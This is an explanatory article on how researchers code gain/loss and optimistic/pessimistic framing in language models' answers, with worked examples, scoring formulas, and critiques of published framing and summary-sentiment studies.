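# Coding the valence of frames in language models' free-form answers

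## What is the valence of a frame, and why code it in a model's answers?

A frame is the way a text presents a fact, including the wording, the place and space the fact gets, and what the writer leaves out. The valence of a frame is whether it makes the thing described look better or worse. If 80 of every 100 patients are still alive five years after a treatment, a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) could tell a patient who asks about it that the treatment has an 80% survival rate after five years, or that it has a 20% mortality rate within five years. Both answers are true and report the same result, but naming survival gives the first a positive valence and naming mortality gives the second a negative one.

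The difference matters because people act on it. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, report that people reliably accept this treatment more often when they read the survival rate. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) asked three groups to choose between surgery and radiation therapy, and all three found surgery substantially more attractive when given the probability of living instead of the probability of dying. A systematic review of 40 experiments, *Describing treatment effects to patients. How they are expressed makes a difference*, found that people were about 1.5 times as likely to prefer surgery under survival wording. If a language model tends to use one wording, it affects everyone who asks it the question, not just one doctor's patients.

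### The vocabulary of coding

To find out whether a model has such a preference, researchers have to code the frames in many answers and then count them. In social science, coding means labeling each piece of text according to written rules, which form the codebook. The piece of text that receives one label is the coding unit, which may be a clause, a sentence matched to a particular fact, or a whole answer.

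The choice of coding unit changes the result. Suppose a model writes, "Eight in ten patients are alive after five years. Serious infections also occur." A coder who labels each sentence records one positive and one negative label. If the coder gives the whole answer a single label instead, the codebook must specify whether that label is "mixed" or is based on the opening sentence or the more serious fact.

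A trained coder has practised with the codebook and settled disagreements with other coders before labelling the study's data. This training guards against coders staying anchored to their first impressions, which would make the study measure their reading of the text instead of the text itself. Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) discuss this problem as "coder frames" in *Computational frame analysis revisited*. A large language model (LLM) coder is a model that receives the codebook and the text and assigns the labels. Many researchers call it an LLM judge. When the text is a model's answer, one model is labelling the output of another.

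Researchers have used the word "frame" for different things, and *Implications of Framing Effects* (Druckman, 2001) collects competing definitions. Some researchers define a frame as a principle of selection and emphasis in the communication. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman defined it as the decision-maker's conception of the acts and outcomes involved. Coders see only the communication, so the label "negative frame" records how an answer presents a fact. Researchers have to test separately whether readers come to think of the fact negatively.

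### Equivalence and emphasis

The survival and mortality answers are equivalence frames, which word the same fact differently, so if one is true the other must be too. An emphasis frame stresses some true facts over others, and its alternatives are not logically equivalent. Kunjar and colleagues illustrate both with smoking. They treat "Quitting smoking will increase your lifespan" and "Continuing to smoke will decrease your lifespan" as equivalent. Warnings about the smoker's own health and about second-hand smoke in the family are emphasis frames, because they make separate claims.

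Some emphasis frames do not differ in valence from their alternatives. In an example from *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, one politician stresses the moral consequences of families becoming homeless and another stresses the cost of emergency shelters, but homelessness looks bad in both frames. Emphasis has a valence when some of the competing facts are favourable to a thing and others are unfavourable to it, as when a model spends three sentences on a drug's benefits and half a sentence on its side effects.

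Communication researchers disagree about whether emphasis should count as framing. *The End of Framing as we Know it* (Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar, 2016) argues that it should not. The paper traces equivalence framing to psychology, where experimenters held the content fixed and varied its presentation, and emphasis framing to sociology, where selecting one set of facts over another is enough to make a frame. Under the looser sociological definition, almost any difference between two messages is a difference in framing, which makes experiments hard to interpret. If smokers respond more strongly to the warning about their families, it may simply be because that warning is the better argument.

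Cacciatore and colleagues also believe that emphasis and presentation involve different mental processes. Emphasis makes a consideration more salient, which should happen to some degree for everyone who reads the message. Presentation calls up a way of interpreting the information, so it should affect only readers who already have that interpretation available. Cacciatore and colleagues would therefore confine framing research to equivalence frames. At the least, they want researchers to name the type of framing they mean instead of using "framing" as a catch-all.

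The framing scholar Paul D'Angelo takes the opposing view. Citing his *Framing Theory and Journalism* (2019), Kunjar and colleagues object that strictly equivalent wordings cover too little of what journalists do when they frame an issue, so their study of news coverage of the 2022 mpox epidemic in the United States deals with emphasis. *Framing Theory* quotes older advice that also supports studying emphasis. The political communication scholar Robert Entman told researchers to look for "the presence or absence of certain keywords", among other signs. Leaving a keyword out is a matter of selection, which comparing equivalent wordings would not reveal.

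For free-form answers from language models, D'Angelo's objection seems stronger. A model that explains a drug in four paragraphs words some facts favourably or unfavourably, but it also orders them, gives some more space than others and omits many. A codebook limited to equivalence frames would miss most of this. Content remains a concern, however, because if two models mention different side effects, a difference in valence between them may reflect what they reported as much as how they reported it. Separate codes for wording and emphasis at least distinguish the two, which is roughly the minimum that Cacciatore and colleagues ask for.

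### Attribute, risky choice and goal framing

Psychologists commonly sort framing effects with a typology from Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*. In attribute framing, a favourable or unfavourable wording describes one property of one thing. The treatment example is one case, and ground beef labelled "75% lean" or "25% fat" is another. People rate the beef higher under the "lean" label. They also give research teams more money when they read the teams' success rates instead of the matching failure rates. Levin and colleagues call this pattern a valence-consistent shift, because evaluations move in the direction of the wording.

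Risky choice framing involves two options, usually a sure thing and a gamble. The standard case is the disease problem from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. Participants imagined a disease that was expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programs. One group read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the sure option. Another group read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would. In that group, 78% chose the gamble.

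The expected number of survivors is 200 under every option, since one third of 600 is 200, so people have no arithmetic reason to switch. Tversky and Kahneman explain the switch with their prospect theory, in which people avoid risk when they think about gains and seek it when they think about losses. The equivalence of the two wordings may not be exact, because the reader of "200 people will be saved" has to infer what happens to the other 400. Sher and McKenzie accept the equivalence but cite two papers that question it.

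Goal framing concerns appeals to do something, such as wear a seat belt. The speaker can describe the advantages of doing it or the disadvantages of not doing it. According to *Framing Effects*, an encyclopedia entry by Sher and McKenzie, the most common result is that people comply more often when they hear about the disadvantages.

The labels "positive" and "negative" are incomplete until the codebook specifies what they apply to. In goal framing, for example, the sentence "Without a seat belt you are more likely to die" names a bad outcome but makes the seat belt look good. Similarly, both programs in the disease problem are described with the same "saved" wording, but that wording makes one of them more attractive relative to the other.

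### What a reader can learn from the choice of frame

In these experiments, the researcher chose the frame and the participants reacted to it. *Speakers choice of frame in binary choice* notes that early framing studies paid little attention to the source of the message. In ordinary life, the speaker chooses the words, and that choice may itself carry information.

McKenzie and Nelson (2003), in *What a Speaker's Choice of Frame Reveals*, tested this with cups of water and medical treatments. Participants acting as speakers were more likely to describe a treatment by its mortality rate when that rate was above the reference point (the initial, expected or normal level of a quantity) than when it was below. Participants acting as listeners could work out the reference point from the speaker's wording.

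Sher and McKenzie describe a follow-up with dice in which participants' expectations changed how they described the same outcome. Participants rolled a die six times and reported the outcome. Some dice had one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When black came up exactly three times, 83% of participants whose die had one black side described the result by the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those whose die had five.

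A listener could use this choice of wording to judge which colour is rare. If everyone who did not count the black rolls counted the white ones, and the listener starts out thinking that both kinds of die are equally likely, then hearing "black three out of six times" should raise the listener's probability that black is the rare colour to 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. Hearing the same rolls described by the white count should lower it to 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or about 21%. In general, if a speaker is more likely to use wording A when some condition holds, then hearing A instead of B is evidence for that condition.

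People seem to make such inferences without noticing. In another experiment, participants had a full glass and an empty one, poured water from one to the other, and then had to set out either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Those asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the glass that had started full. Follow-up questionnaires showed that participants had not realised what the experiment was about.

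A frame can also reveal what the speaker thinks of the thing described. Participants who read about an excellent research team were much more likely to report its success rate than participants who read about a terrible team with the same record. In an unpublished experiment, Sher and McKenzie gave people the disease problem with both outcomes stated (200 saved and 400 dead), asked which program they preferred, and then had them describe the options to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. Both groups described the gamble in much the same mix of terms. Sher and McKenzie present the result as preliminary.

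Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, introduced the term "information equivalence" for something ordinary framing studies had overlooked. Two frames are information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. "75% lean" and "25% fat" are logically equivalent but may well not be information equivalent. The older explanation of the beef result, as Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) summarise it, is that "lean" has more pleasant associations, which makes the reader's response a kind of error. The newer explanation is that the reader sensibly infers that the beef is leaner than usual. Sher and McKenzie say they do not know whether information leaked by the choice of frame plays an important part in risky choice framing.

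A valence code therefore describes an answer's wording but can't establish whether that wording is biased. The phrase "20% mortality" alerts a patient to an unusually dangerous treatment if comparable treatments have a mortality rate of 5%, but it hides that the treatment is relatively safe if their rate is 50%. The correct label is negative in both cases. Judging bias requires a comparison with something outside the text, which the codebook does not supply.

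The speakers in these experiments were people, and a language model's wording may not depend on reference points as theirs did. If a model reports survival rates regardless of what is normal for the treatment, readers could still infer that survival is unusually high when it is not. Detecting this would require coding many answers about treatments whose rates fall above and below the norm.

### The frame in the prompt and the frame in the answer

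Research on framing and language models can address two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether a frame in the prompt (the text a user gives the model) affects the model's choices. A researcher can test this by presenting the disease problem in the "saved" wording and in the "die" wording and checking whether the model picks a different program. The model takes the listener's role, and its choices are the data. The researcher doesn't need to code the frames for valence, having written them.

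The other question is which frame the model chooses when it reports a fact. Here the model is the speaker, and the data are its sentences, which someone has to code. Answering one question does not answer the other, because a model could pick the same program under both wordings and still describe nearly every treatment by its survival rate.

A question's frame can carry over into the model's answer. If a user asks about a treatment's mortality rate and the model replies with a mortality rate, the negative frame may only repeat the one in the question. Sher and McKenzie's committee task suggests a way to avoid this. Researchers can state both outcomes in the prompt, without favoring either wording, and let the model choose which to report.

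## How is gain versus loss wording coded?

Gain wording describes an outcome by what people gain or keep, and loss wording by what they lose or miss. A coder tells them apart by comparing each statement with its complement, the equivalence frame that states the same fact from the other side ("20% die" for "80% survive"). When a prompt states both outcomes and leaves the model to choose between them, the simplest method is to code which one the model reports.

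A coder can apply the following procedure to any answer:

1. Find every statement of an outcome, meaning something that happens or may happen and that people would normally want or want to avoid. One sentence may contain several.
2. Write down the complement of each statement. It must state the same fact, and a writer might plausibly have used it instead.
3. Record which side the answer states. If the answer gives both sides of the same fact, even in separate sentences, record both.
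4. Assign a code: "gain" for the favourable side, "loss" for the unfavourable side, "both" when the answer gives the two together, and "not codable" when there is no plausible complement.

Requiring a complement excludes some statements that look like loss frames. "Serious infections also occur" names a bad outcome, but the only equivalent that names the good outcome is something like "Not every patient escapes infection", which hardly anyone would write. The statement that infections occur still affects the answer's valence, but through emphasis, so it needs a different code. Words such as "rare" cause a similar problem. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) point out in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* that patients interpret these words in widely varying ways. Two coders could therefore write different complements for "Side effects are rare".

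### Good or bad, attained or avoided

"Survives" and "avoids death" describe the same patients, but the first names a good outcome and the second a bad one. Health-message researchers therefore ask two questions about each statement: whether the outcome it names is good or bad, and whether people attain it or avoid it (or, for a good outcome, miss it). The answers sort statements into four categories.

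*A theory-based and data-driven approach to promoting physical activity through message-based interventions* names the four cells and gives an example of each. In a gain message, exercise will bring good health, and in a non-loss message, it will avert a rise in blood pressure. In a non-gain message, people who sit for many hours will miss the benefits of a healthy circulatory system, and in a loss message, their lung capacity will decrease. A codebook is clearer if it describes the cells as "good attained", "bad avoided", "good missed" and "bad attained", because "gain" and "loss" are also the usual names for the two codes that remain after merging.

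Most studies merge the four cells into two, but researchers disagree about whether avoided harm counts as gain or loss. Okuhara, Ishikawa and colleagues (2014), in *Identification of gain- and loss-framed cancer screening messages*, count the harms that screening avoids as gain and the benefits that people miss without it as loss. Similarly, *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* treats a 99% likelihood of not having a disease as positive framing. By contrast, *Lumen* (2021), a framework for detecting attempts at influence in text, includes in loss a promise that a product can help people avoid an outcome. *A Web-Based Intervention to Increase Smokers’ Intentions to Participate* also says that loss-framed messages mostly present the likelihood of avoiding something undesirable.

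If a model wrote "80% of patients avoid death" in every answer, two of these definitions would therefore code all its answers as gain frames, and the other two would code them all as loss frames. Readers can convert one result into the other if researchers publish counts for all four cells, but not if they publish only the merged counts.

For a single statistic, it is probably better to give the same code to wordings that count the same patients, as Okuhara and colleagues do. "80% survive" and "80% avoid death" share a code because both count the patients who live, and "20% die" and "20% do not survive" share the other because both count the patients who die. The code then records which side the model reported, survivors or deaths.

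It does ignore that "avoids death" makes the reader think about death, and readers may well react to that. *Verbal Descriptions Accompanying Numeric Information About the Risk* sets out hypotheses about four descriptions of a medical risk: "low", "not high", "high" and "not low". The hypotheses are that patients will respond worse to "not high" than to "low", and better to "not low" than to "high", although the paper classes both descriptions in each pair as having the same valence. These are predictions, not findings, but they are a good reason to keep the cells separate until the last step.

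### Eight sentences

The table applies the scheme to the treatment after which 80 of every 100 patients are alive five years later. The comparisons use a hypothetical five-year survival rate of only 60 in every 100 without the treatment. The last sentence in the table uses a different measure because survival has an obvious complement, death.

| Sentence | Cell | Merged code |
|---|---|---|
| "80% of patients are alive after five years." | good attained | gain |
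| "80% of patients avoid death for at least five years." | bad avoided | gain |
| "There is a 20% chance of not surviving five years." | good missed | loss |
| "20% of patients die within five years." | bad attained | loss |
| "After five years, 80 of 100 patients are alive and 20 have died." | good attained and bad attained | both |
| "The treatment halves the risk of dying within five years." | bad avoided | gain (relative) |
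| "The treatment cuts five-year deaths from 40 to 20 per 100 patients." | bad avoided | gain (absolute) |
| "Average HbA1c fell from 8.0% to 7.8%." | none | not codable |

A keyword search miscodes negations. "A 20% chance of not surviving" contains a form of the word "survive", and "avoid death" contains "death", so a program that counted those words would give both phrases the wrong merged code. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of wording to test language models. Its 2,880 prompts about high-stakes decisions paired "80% chance of success" with "20% chance of not succeeding". The loss frame belongs in the "good missed" cell because it describes a good outcome that may not happen.

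Comparisons need an extra code for whether the number is relative or absolute. The treatment changes the outcome for 20 of every 100 patients, however a writer words it. In relative terms, though, each of the four cells gives a different number:

- Good attained: the treatment raises survival by a third (from 60 to 80).
- Bad avoided: the treatment cuts deaths by half (from 40 to 20).
- Good missed: going without the treatment cuts survival by a quarter (from 80 to 60).
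- Bad attained: going without the treatment doubles deaths (from 20 to 40).

An answer containing "doubles" and one containing "by a quarter" both receive a loss code, but "doubles" makes the treatment sound far more important. The gain and loss codes record only direction, so researchers who want to capture this difference must also code the scale.

A coder can label a statistic as gain or loss if it has a natural complement. *Digital health tools and point solutions* has an example of one, a screening tool that gives a definite answer about skin cancer in 40% of cases and an indeterminate one in 60%. The paper's example of HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar used in diabetes care, has no natural complement. HbA1c is the percentage of a person's haemoglobin that has sugar attached, but no doctor would tell a patient that 92.2% of their haemoglobin has none. A model can still present an HbA1c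 result favourably. In the example, one company's app lowers average HbA1c from 8.0% to 7.8% and a competitor's lowers it from 8.0% to 7.9%, so the first company can advertise a drop of 0.2 points against 0.1, or a result that is 100% better. Coders should use the codes for scale and description for this result.

### Scoring a whole answer

A long answer may contain many outcome statements, and researchers usually want one number for it. A simple score is

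(gain − loss) / codable statements,

where the codable statements are those with a code of gain, loss or both. The score runs from −1, when every codable statement is a loss, to 1, when every one is a gain. Suppose an answer has three gain statements, one loss statement, one two-sided statement and two that are not codable. Its score is (3 − 1) / 5 = 0.4.

Researchers should leave an answer with no codable statements unscored rather than record it as zero, because zero means that the gains and losses balance or that every statement is two-sided. An answer with one codable statement can score only −1, 0 or 1, so a model that writes short answers will produce more extreme scores than one that writes long answers, even if both have the same underlying preference. It therefore helps to report the number of codable statements next to the score.

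The score also depends on whether coders label sentences or facts. Suppose an answer contains one gain statement about side effects, followed by "After five years, 80 of 100 patients are alive. The other 20 have died." A coder who labels each sentence records two gains and one loss, for a score of 1/3. A coder who labels each fact records one gain and one two-sided statement, for a score of 1/2. Coding by fact seems preferable because the score should reflect whether the reader got both sides, regardless of how the writer divided them into sentences. It also prevents the score from rising when an answer repeats the same survival rate in its introduction and summary, since repetition is a matter of emphasis.

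Wu, Fetterman and colleagues (2024) provide a precedent for this kind of score in *Quitting on TikTok*, which coded 412 short English-language videos about quitting vaping. They argue that a coder can properly understand a frame only within a theme, so they listed six themes, including physical health, addiction and money. For each theme, they recorded whether the video contained a gain frame and whether it contained a loss frame. That made 12 yes-or-no codes per video, and repeating a point did not add to the count. They then divided the number of gain-framed themes by the number of gain-framed plus loss-framed themes. The average was 0.29 for gain and 0.71 for loss, which gives a score of 0.29 − 0.71 = −0.42. Only 277 videos contained any of the themes, so the other 135 had no ratio.

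### What coders have found in health messages

Okuhara and colleagues coded 129 different articles about cancer screening from the 2013 municipal newsletters of Tokyo's 23 central wards, looking for gain and loss in every sentence. The examples of gain sentences in their guidelines include "Detecting cancer early can save your life" and the point that early detection may mean less radical procedures. The loss examples include a warning that people whose cancer goes undetected may have fewer treatment options. An article with only gain and unframed sentences counted as gain-framed, and one with both gain and loss sentences counted as mixed.

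The newsletters contained 87 gain sentences and only six loss sentences. Of the articles, 24.8% were gain-framed, 3.9% were mixed and none were loss-framed. The remaining 71.3% had no framed sentences and mostly gave dates, places and prices. Applying the score to the framed sentences gives (87 − 6) / 93 = 0.87, which is close to the maximum but describes fewer than a third of the articles.

*The identification of framed messages in the New York State Smokers' Quitline* (Latimer, Green and colleagues, 2009) coded the materials of a telephone service that helps people stop smoking. The North American Quitline Consortium's *Identifying Framed Messages in the New York State Smokers' Quitline Materials* (2010) summarises the results. Of 997 printed messages, 21.6% were gain-framed, 13.8% loss-framed and 64.6% unframed. Of 420 informational messages from counsellors to callers, 10.2% were gain-framed,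 1.7% loss-framed and 88.1% unframed. The score (gain minus loss, divided by gain plus loss) is about 0.22 for print and 0.71 for the calls. Counsellors framed few of their messages, but a larger share of those they did frame were gain-framed than in print.

Other public health material also favours gain frames. Okuhara and colleagues cite one study in which 41% of the messages on hand hygiene posters were gain-framed and another in which public health campaigns used only gain frames. They suggest that staff in public institutions may avoid loss frames for fear of upsetting people. The TikTok videos are the exception, perhaps because more than half of them featured people who were still vaping.

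The codebooks behind these frequencies concern appeals to do something, so the frequencies are not a baseline for language models. *Smoking Cessation Messages for Pregnant Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Women* illustrates its gain and loss codes with a typical pair, in which smokers will save money if they quit or lose money if they continue. A bare statistic does not fit such a scheme. Okuhara and colleagues treat "One in 14 women suffer from breast cancer", followed by advice to have mammograms, as unframed. Under the four-step procedure, the statistic is a loss frame, because the writer could have said that 13 in 14 women do not get the disease. Language models answer many questions with statistics like this one, so a codebook for their answers has to cover both statistics and appeals. Each should have its own codes, because a frightening statistic can be part of an argument for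 the benefits of screening.

No published study appears to record whether language models state the gain or the loss side of a statistic when they have no assigned frame. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), one of the closest studies, a language model writes gain-framed and loss-framed messages about exercise, but the system specifies which type to write. Jackson and colleagues studied how chatbots interpret words like "rare" and "common", which describe the size of a risk, not whether it is worded as a gain or a loss. It is therefore unknown whether models lean towards gain wording, as the Tokyo newsletters did.

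### The missing neutral option

A study of unprompted wording would ideally start from a neutral prompt, but a prompt that gives a single probability isn't neutral, because it has to name either the good or the bad outcome. Besides their gain and loss prompts, Zhang and colleagues wrote a "neutral" version that gave the probability of the good outcome without any other gain-oriented wording. They acknowledge that this version still refers to the favourable outcome, and they treat comparisons with it as secondary. If a model answers such a prompt with a gain frame, it may just be copying the prompt's wording.

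The obvious alternative is to state both sides, as in Sher and McKenzie's committee task. *Communicating health risk in chronic kidney disease*, a review of how to explain risks to patients, recommends covering both positive and negative outcomes. But two-sided wording may not have a neutral effect. *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* treats survival and mortality rates together as the neutral frame. Participants who saw both rates, or only survival rates, were more inclined to choose surgery than those who saw only mortality rates. The code "both" therefore means only that the reader received both sides, not that the wording had no influence.

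Two-sided wording is also harder to write than it looks. *Evidence-based patient choice* describes developing a booklet about prostate cancer, which first said that if 45 men out of 100 experience impotence, 55 do not. Some readers felt that the repetition talked down to them, so the revised version said that 55 men out of 100 will have their original level of sexual activity. That reads better, but it moves the statement from "bad avoided" to "good attained". It also makes a slightly different claim, since a man without permanent impotence may still be less sexually active than before. A coder who checks only that 45 and 55 add up to 100 would miss both changes.

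### Mirrored scenarios as test items

Since no single wording is neutral, researchers can use opposite wordings and compare the results. The comparison works only if each topic appears in both wordings. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, asked models to choose between a safe option and a gamble in four scenarios. In the original set, an outbreak and a reserve fund always appeared in gain wording, while a storm and a wildfire always appeared in loss wording. If a model chose the safe option more often in the gain scenarios, the wording could have caused it, or the model could be more cautious with people and money than with equipment and forest.

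To separate the two explanations, Chandramouli and Gernand wrote a mirrored version of every scenario, with the same facts in the opposite frame. In the outbreak scenario, which resembles the disease problem, the safe option changed from 200 people saved to 400 certain deaths. The storm scenario changed from 400 units of equipment destroyed to 200 units saved.

A little algebra shows why this works. Suppose a model picks the safe option at a rate of t for a given topic under loss wording, and at a rate of t + f under gain wording, where f is the effect of the frame. With the original scenarios alone, the difference between the gain and loss averages is

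f + (t₁ + t₂ − t₃ − t₄) / 2,

where topics 1 and 2 are the outbreak and the fund, and topics 3 and 4 are the storm and the wildfire. The second term has nothing to do with wording. When every topic appears equally often in both frames, the t terms cancel and leave f, or its average if the frame matters more for some topics than for others.

The mirrored scenarios made a large difference to the results for one model, GPT-4.1. In some runs, the models could read two, three or four cards with more information about the options before choosing. In those runs, GPT-4.1's gap between gain and loss wording was at most 2 percentage points on the original scenarios, but 22, 12 and 7 points on the mirrored ones, depending on the number of cards. Almost all of the gap on the mirrored scenarios came from the outbreak with 400 certain deaths. Results from the original scenarios alone would have suggested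 that wording hardly affected GPT-4.1 once it had more information.

The analysis also has to give original and mirrored scenarios equal weight. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote two paraphrases of each original scenario but none of the mirrored ones, so pooling every version gives the originals three times the weight. In the pooled results, GPT-4.1's gap is within their 10-point threshold from two cards onwards, but in the balanced results it isn't within the threshold until four cards.

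Mirrored versions must also state the same fact, and Chandramouli and Gernand note that their outbreak pair may not read that way, because only the mirrored version mentions the 400 deaths. To guard against such problems, Zhang and colleagues checked automatically that the two probabilities in each pair were exact complements. Two people then reviewed all 240 underlying scenarios to make sure that neither wording added severity. The loss frame used by Zhang and colleagues, "not succeeding", is also milder than "will die" and belongs to a different cell, so although both studies report effects of loss framing, they tested different wording.

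Merging by side works poorly for the gambles in the outbreak scenarios. As in the disease problem, one version says that either all are saved or no one is, and the other says that either nobody dies or everyone does. Each version describes a good result and a bad one, so a coder who merges by side has to label both versions "both", even though one mentions only saving people and the other only dying. For gambles, merging by the outcome the text names makes more sense, but researchers can do this only if they have kept the four cells.

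The same design can test how a model frames its own answers if an open question replaces the choice. Researchers could present each topic in gain wording, in loss wording, and with both sides stated in varying order. They could ask the model to explain the facts to someone, and then they would code which side it reports. Suppose a model answers with a gain frame 95% of the time after gain prompts and 40% of the time after loss prompts. The 55-point difference measures how much the model follows the prompt's frame. The average of 67.5% suggests a preference for gain, because a model that only copied the frame of its prompts would average 50%.

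The items should also vary the percentages. At an 80% survival rate, "80% survive" is both the gain frame and the statement with the larger number, so a model that always reports the larger number would appear to prefer gain frames. At a 20% survival rate, the same habit would lead it to write "80% die". Zhang and colleagues set the chance of the good outcome at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% in their prompts, and a test with those four levels would distinguish a preference for gain frames from a preference for larger numbers.

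## How is optimistic or pessimistic description of the same fact coded?

A gain or loss code records which side of a fact an answer reports, but a model can describe either side optimistically or pessimistically. "Only 20% of patients die" and "As many as 20% of patients die" are both loss frames, but "only" plays the deaths down and "as many as" plays them up. To code this difference, a coder needs to compare each version with a plain statement of the same side of the fact, "20% of patients die."

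The main mistake is to label a plain statement about deaths pessimistic because death is bad, even though the wording is neutral. Coders can avoid this by giving each statement two codes. Fact valence records whether the fact itself counts for or against the thing described. Wording valence records whether the description makes the fact look better or worse than a plain statement would. The table shows how the two codes combine for a hypothetical painkiller.

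| Fact valence | Pessimistic wording | Plain wording | Optimistic wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | "As many as 20 in 100 patients suffer nausea." | "20 in 100 patients have nausea." | "Only 20 in 100 patients have any nausea." |
| Favourable | "No more than 70 in 100 patients get relief." | "70 in 100 patients get relief." | "An impressive 70 in 100 patients get relief." |

A coder who asks only whether each sentence sounds positive or negative will probably label all of the top row negative and all of the bottom row positive. Those labels reflect the fact valence rather than the wording. A model that mentions more side effects than other models would then look pessimistic, even if it described them all plainly.

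*Sentiment Analysis in the News* (2013) draws the same distinction for newspapers. Researchers had developed sentiment analysis, the automatic labelling of text as positive or negative, mostly on product and film reviews, where each text has one obvious target. News articles have many targets, and they report events that are good or bad whatever the journalist thinks. The paper therefore divides the work into three tasks: define the target, separate good and bad news from good and bad sentiment about the target, and count only opinions stated explicitly in the text.

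All three tasks matter for language models' answers too. In "Aggressive cancers often respond well to this drug", "aggressive" is negative about the cancer, not the drug, so the coder has to know which one is the target. Under the rule about explicit opinion, the coder doesn't use outside knowledge to choose the label, so "20 in 100 patients have nausea" counts as plain wording even if other painkillers cause less nausea.

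One overall rating is a poor substitute for the two codes. *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs* (2025) takes clearly positive or negative statements, adds a clause with the opposite sentiment, and compares how people and language models judge the result. Positive reframing of a negative statement affected both groups more than negative reframing of a positive one. Coders who give a single overall label may therefore notice cheerful wording of bad news more readily than gloomy wording of good news. If a model used both equally often, their labels would make it look more optimistic than it is.

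### Counting changes in sentiment

When the answer is a summary, researchers can partly avoid mistaking bad news for pessimistic framing by comparing the summary with its source. A summary of bad news should still be bad news, so a different sentiment label suggests that the model changed something. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to four older models: GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-mini. Each model summarised 1,000 news interviews from NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. A fifth model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled every source and summary as positive, neutral or negative.

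Their measure is the framing-change fraction,

φ = (1/n) × Σ 1[f_c ≠ f_s],

where n is the number of texts, f_c is the label of a source text (the "context") and f_s is the label of its summary. The term 1[f_c ≠ f_s] equals 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match, so φ is the share of summaries whose label changed. The average over the four models and two kinds of text was 21.86%.

The published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), reports an average of 26.42%. The average rose because Alessa and colleagues, at a peer reviewer's request, added two newer models with higher rates. Qwen3-4B changed the label of 45.9% of the interviews and 27.8% of the reviews, and Gemma-3-27B changed 41.9% and 26.5%.

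A change rate counts a summary that became gloomier the same way as one that became more cheerful. For the four older models, however, Alessa and colleagues report how often each label changed to each of the others, and subtracting the downward moves from the upward ones gives the net shift.

| Model and source | Changed | More positive | More negative | Net shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
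| GPT-3.5-turbo, interviews | 24.8% | 14.2% | 10.6% | +3.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, interviews | 21.9% | 11.6% | 10.3% | +1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, interviews | 22.1% | 12.0% | 10.1% | +1.9 |
| Phi-3-mini, interviews | 26.2% | 16.4% | 9.8% | +6.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, reviews | 16.0% | 7.9% | 8.1% | −0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, reviews | 14.5% | 6.5% | 8.0% | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, reviews | 14.9% | 7.6% | 7.3% | +0.3 |
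| Phi-3-mini, reviews | 34.5% | 10.7% | 23.8% | −13.1 |

GPT-3.5-turbo changed the label of almost a quarter of the interviews, but most of those changes cancel out, leaving a net shift of 3.6 points. On reviews, three of the four models have almost no net shift. Alessa and colleagues conclude that the models tend to downplay positive sentiment in reviews, because the most common change was from positive to neutral. That is a fair description of Phi-3-mini, but for the other three models, upward changes offset most or all of the changes from positive to neutral.

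The net shift also needs careful interpretation because it depends on the mix of sources. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 reviews are positive and 150 are negative, and that a model summarizes one in ten of each as neutral. It would make 70 summaries more negative and 15 more positive, for a net shift of −5.5 points, although it toned down praise and criticism at the same rate. For a set of mostly negative interviews, the same tendency would produce a positive net shift. This tendency may explain part of the results in the table, since the most common change was from negative to neutral in interviews and from positive to neutral in reviews. To find out, researchers would need separate rates for positive, neutral and negative sources.

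Remedies are also hard to judge because the change rate doesn't record direction. Alessa and colleagues tried 18, including one that makes negative words less likely as the model writes. That remedy gave Llama-3-8B its lowest change rate on reviews, 13.6% instead of 14.5%. But suppressing negative words could itself tilt the summaries towards optimism, and the change rate would not show it.

### How accurate were the sentiment labels?

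Alessa and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini predict the star ratings of 500 Amazon reviews. They counted one or two stars as negative, three as neutral, and four or five as positive. The model's category matched the reviewer's 92% of the time, compared with 91% for GPT-4-turbo and 89% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

This is good accuracy for guessing ratings, but the study used the labels for something else. The test included no interviews or summaries, and it used a different question. In the study, according to the replies to the peer reviewers, the prompt asked GPT-4o-mini to "classify the framing of this text" as positive, negative or neutral. An interview about a flood has no star rating, and someone asked to classify its "framing" could reasonably label either the flood or the way the speakers describe it.

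An error rate of 8% can also produce many false changes, because every comparison uses two labels. Suppose a review and its summary have the same true sentiment, GPT-4o-mini labels each correctly 92% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It would then label both correctly in about 85% of cases (0.92 × 0.92). The labels would differ in nearly all the others, for a false change rate of about 15%. Three of the four models had change rates between 14.5% and 16.0% on reviews.

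The real number of false changes is probably lower, because a summary repeats much of its source and GPT-4o-mini is likely to misread both in the same way. Still, a rate of 15% is not good evidence that a model reframes reviews. The net shift is less affected by misreadings, since those that are equally common in sources and summaries cancel out. Phi-3-mini's shift of −13.1 points on reviews is much harder to explain by random error.

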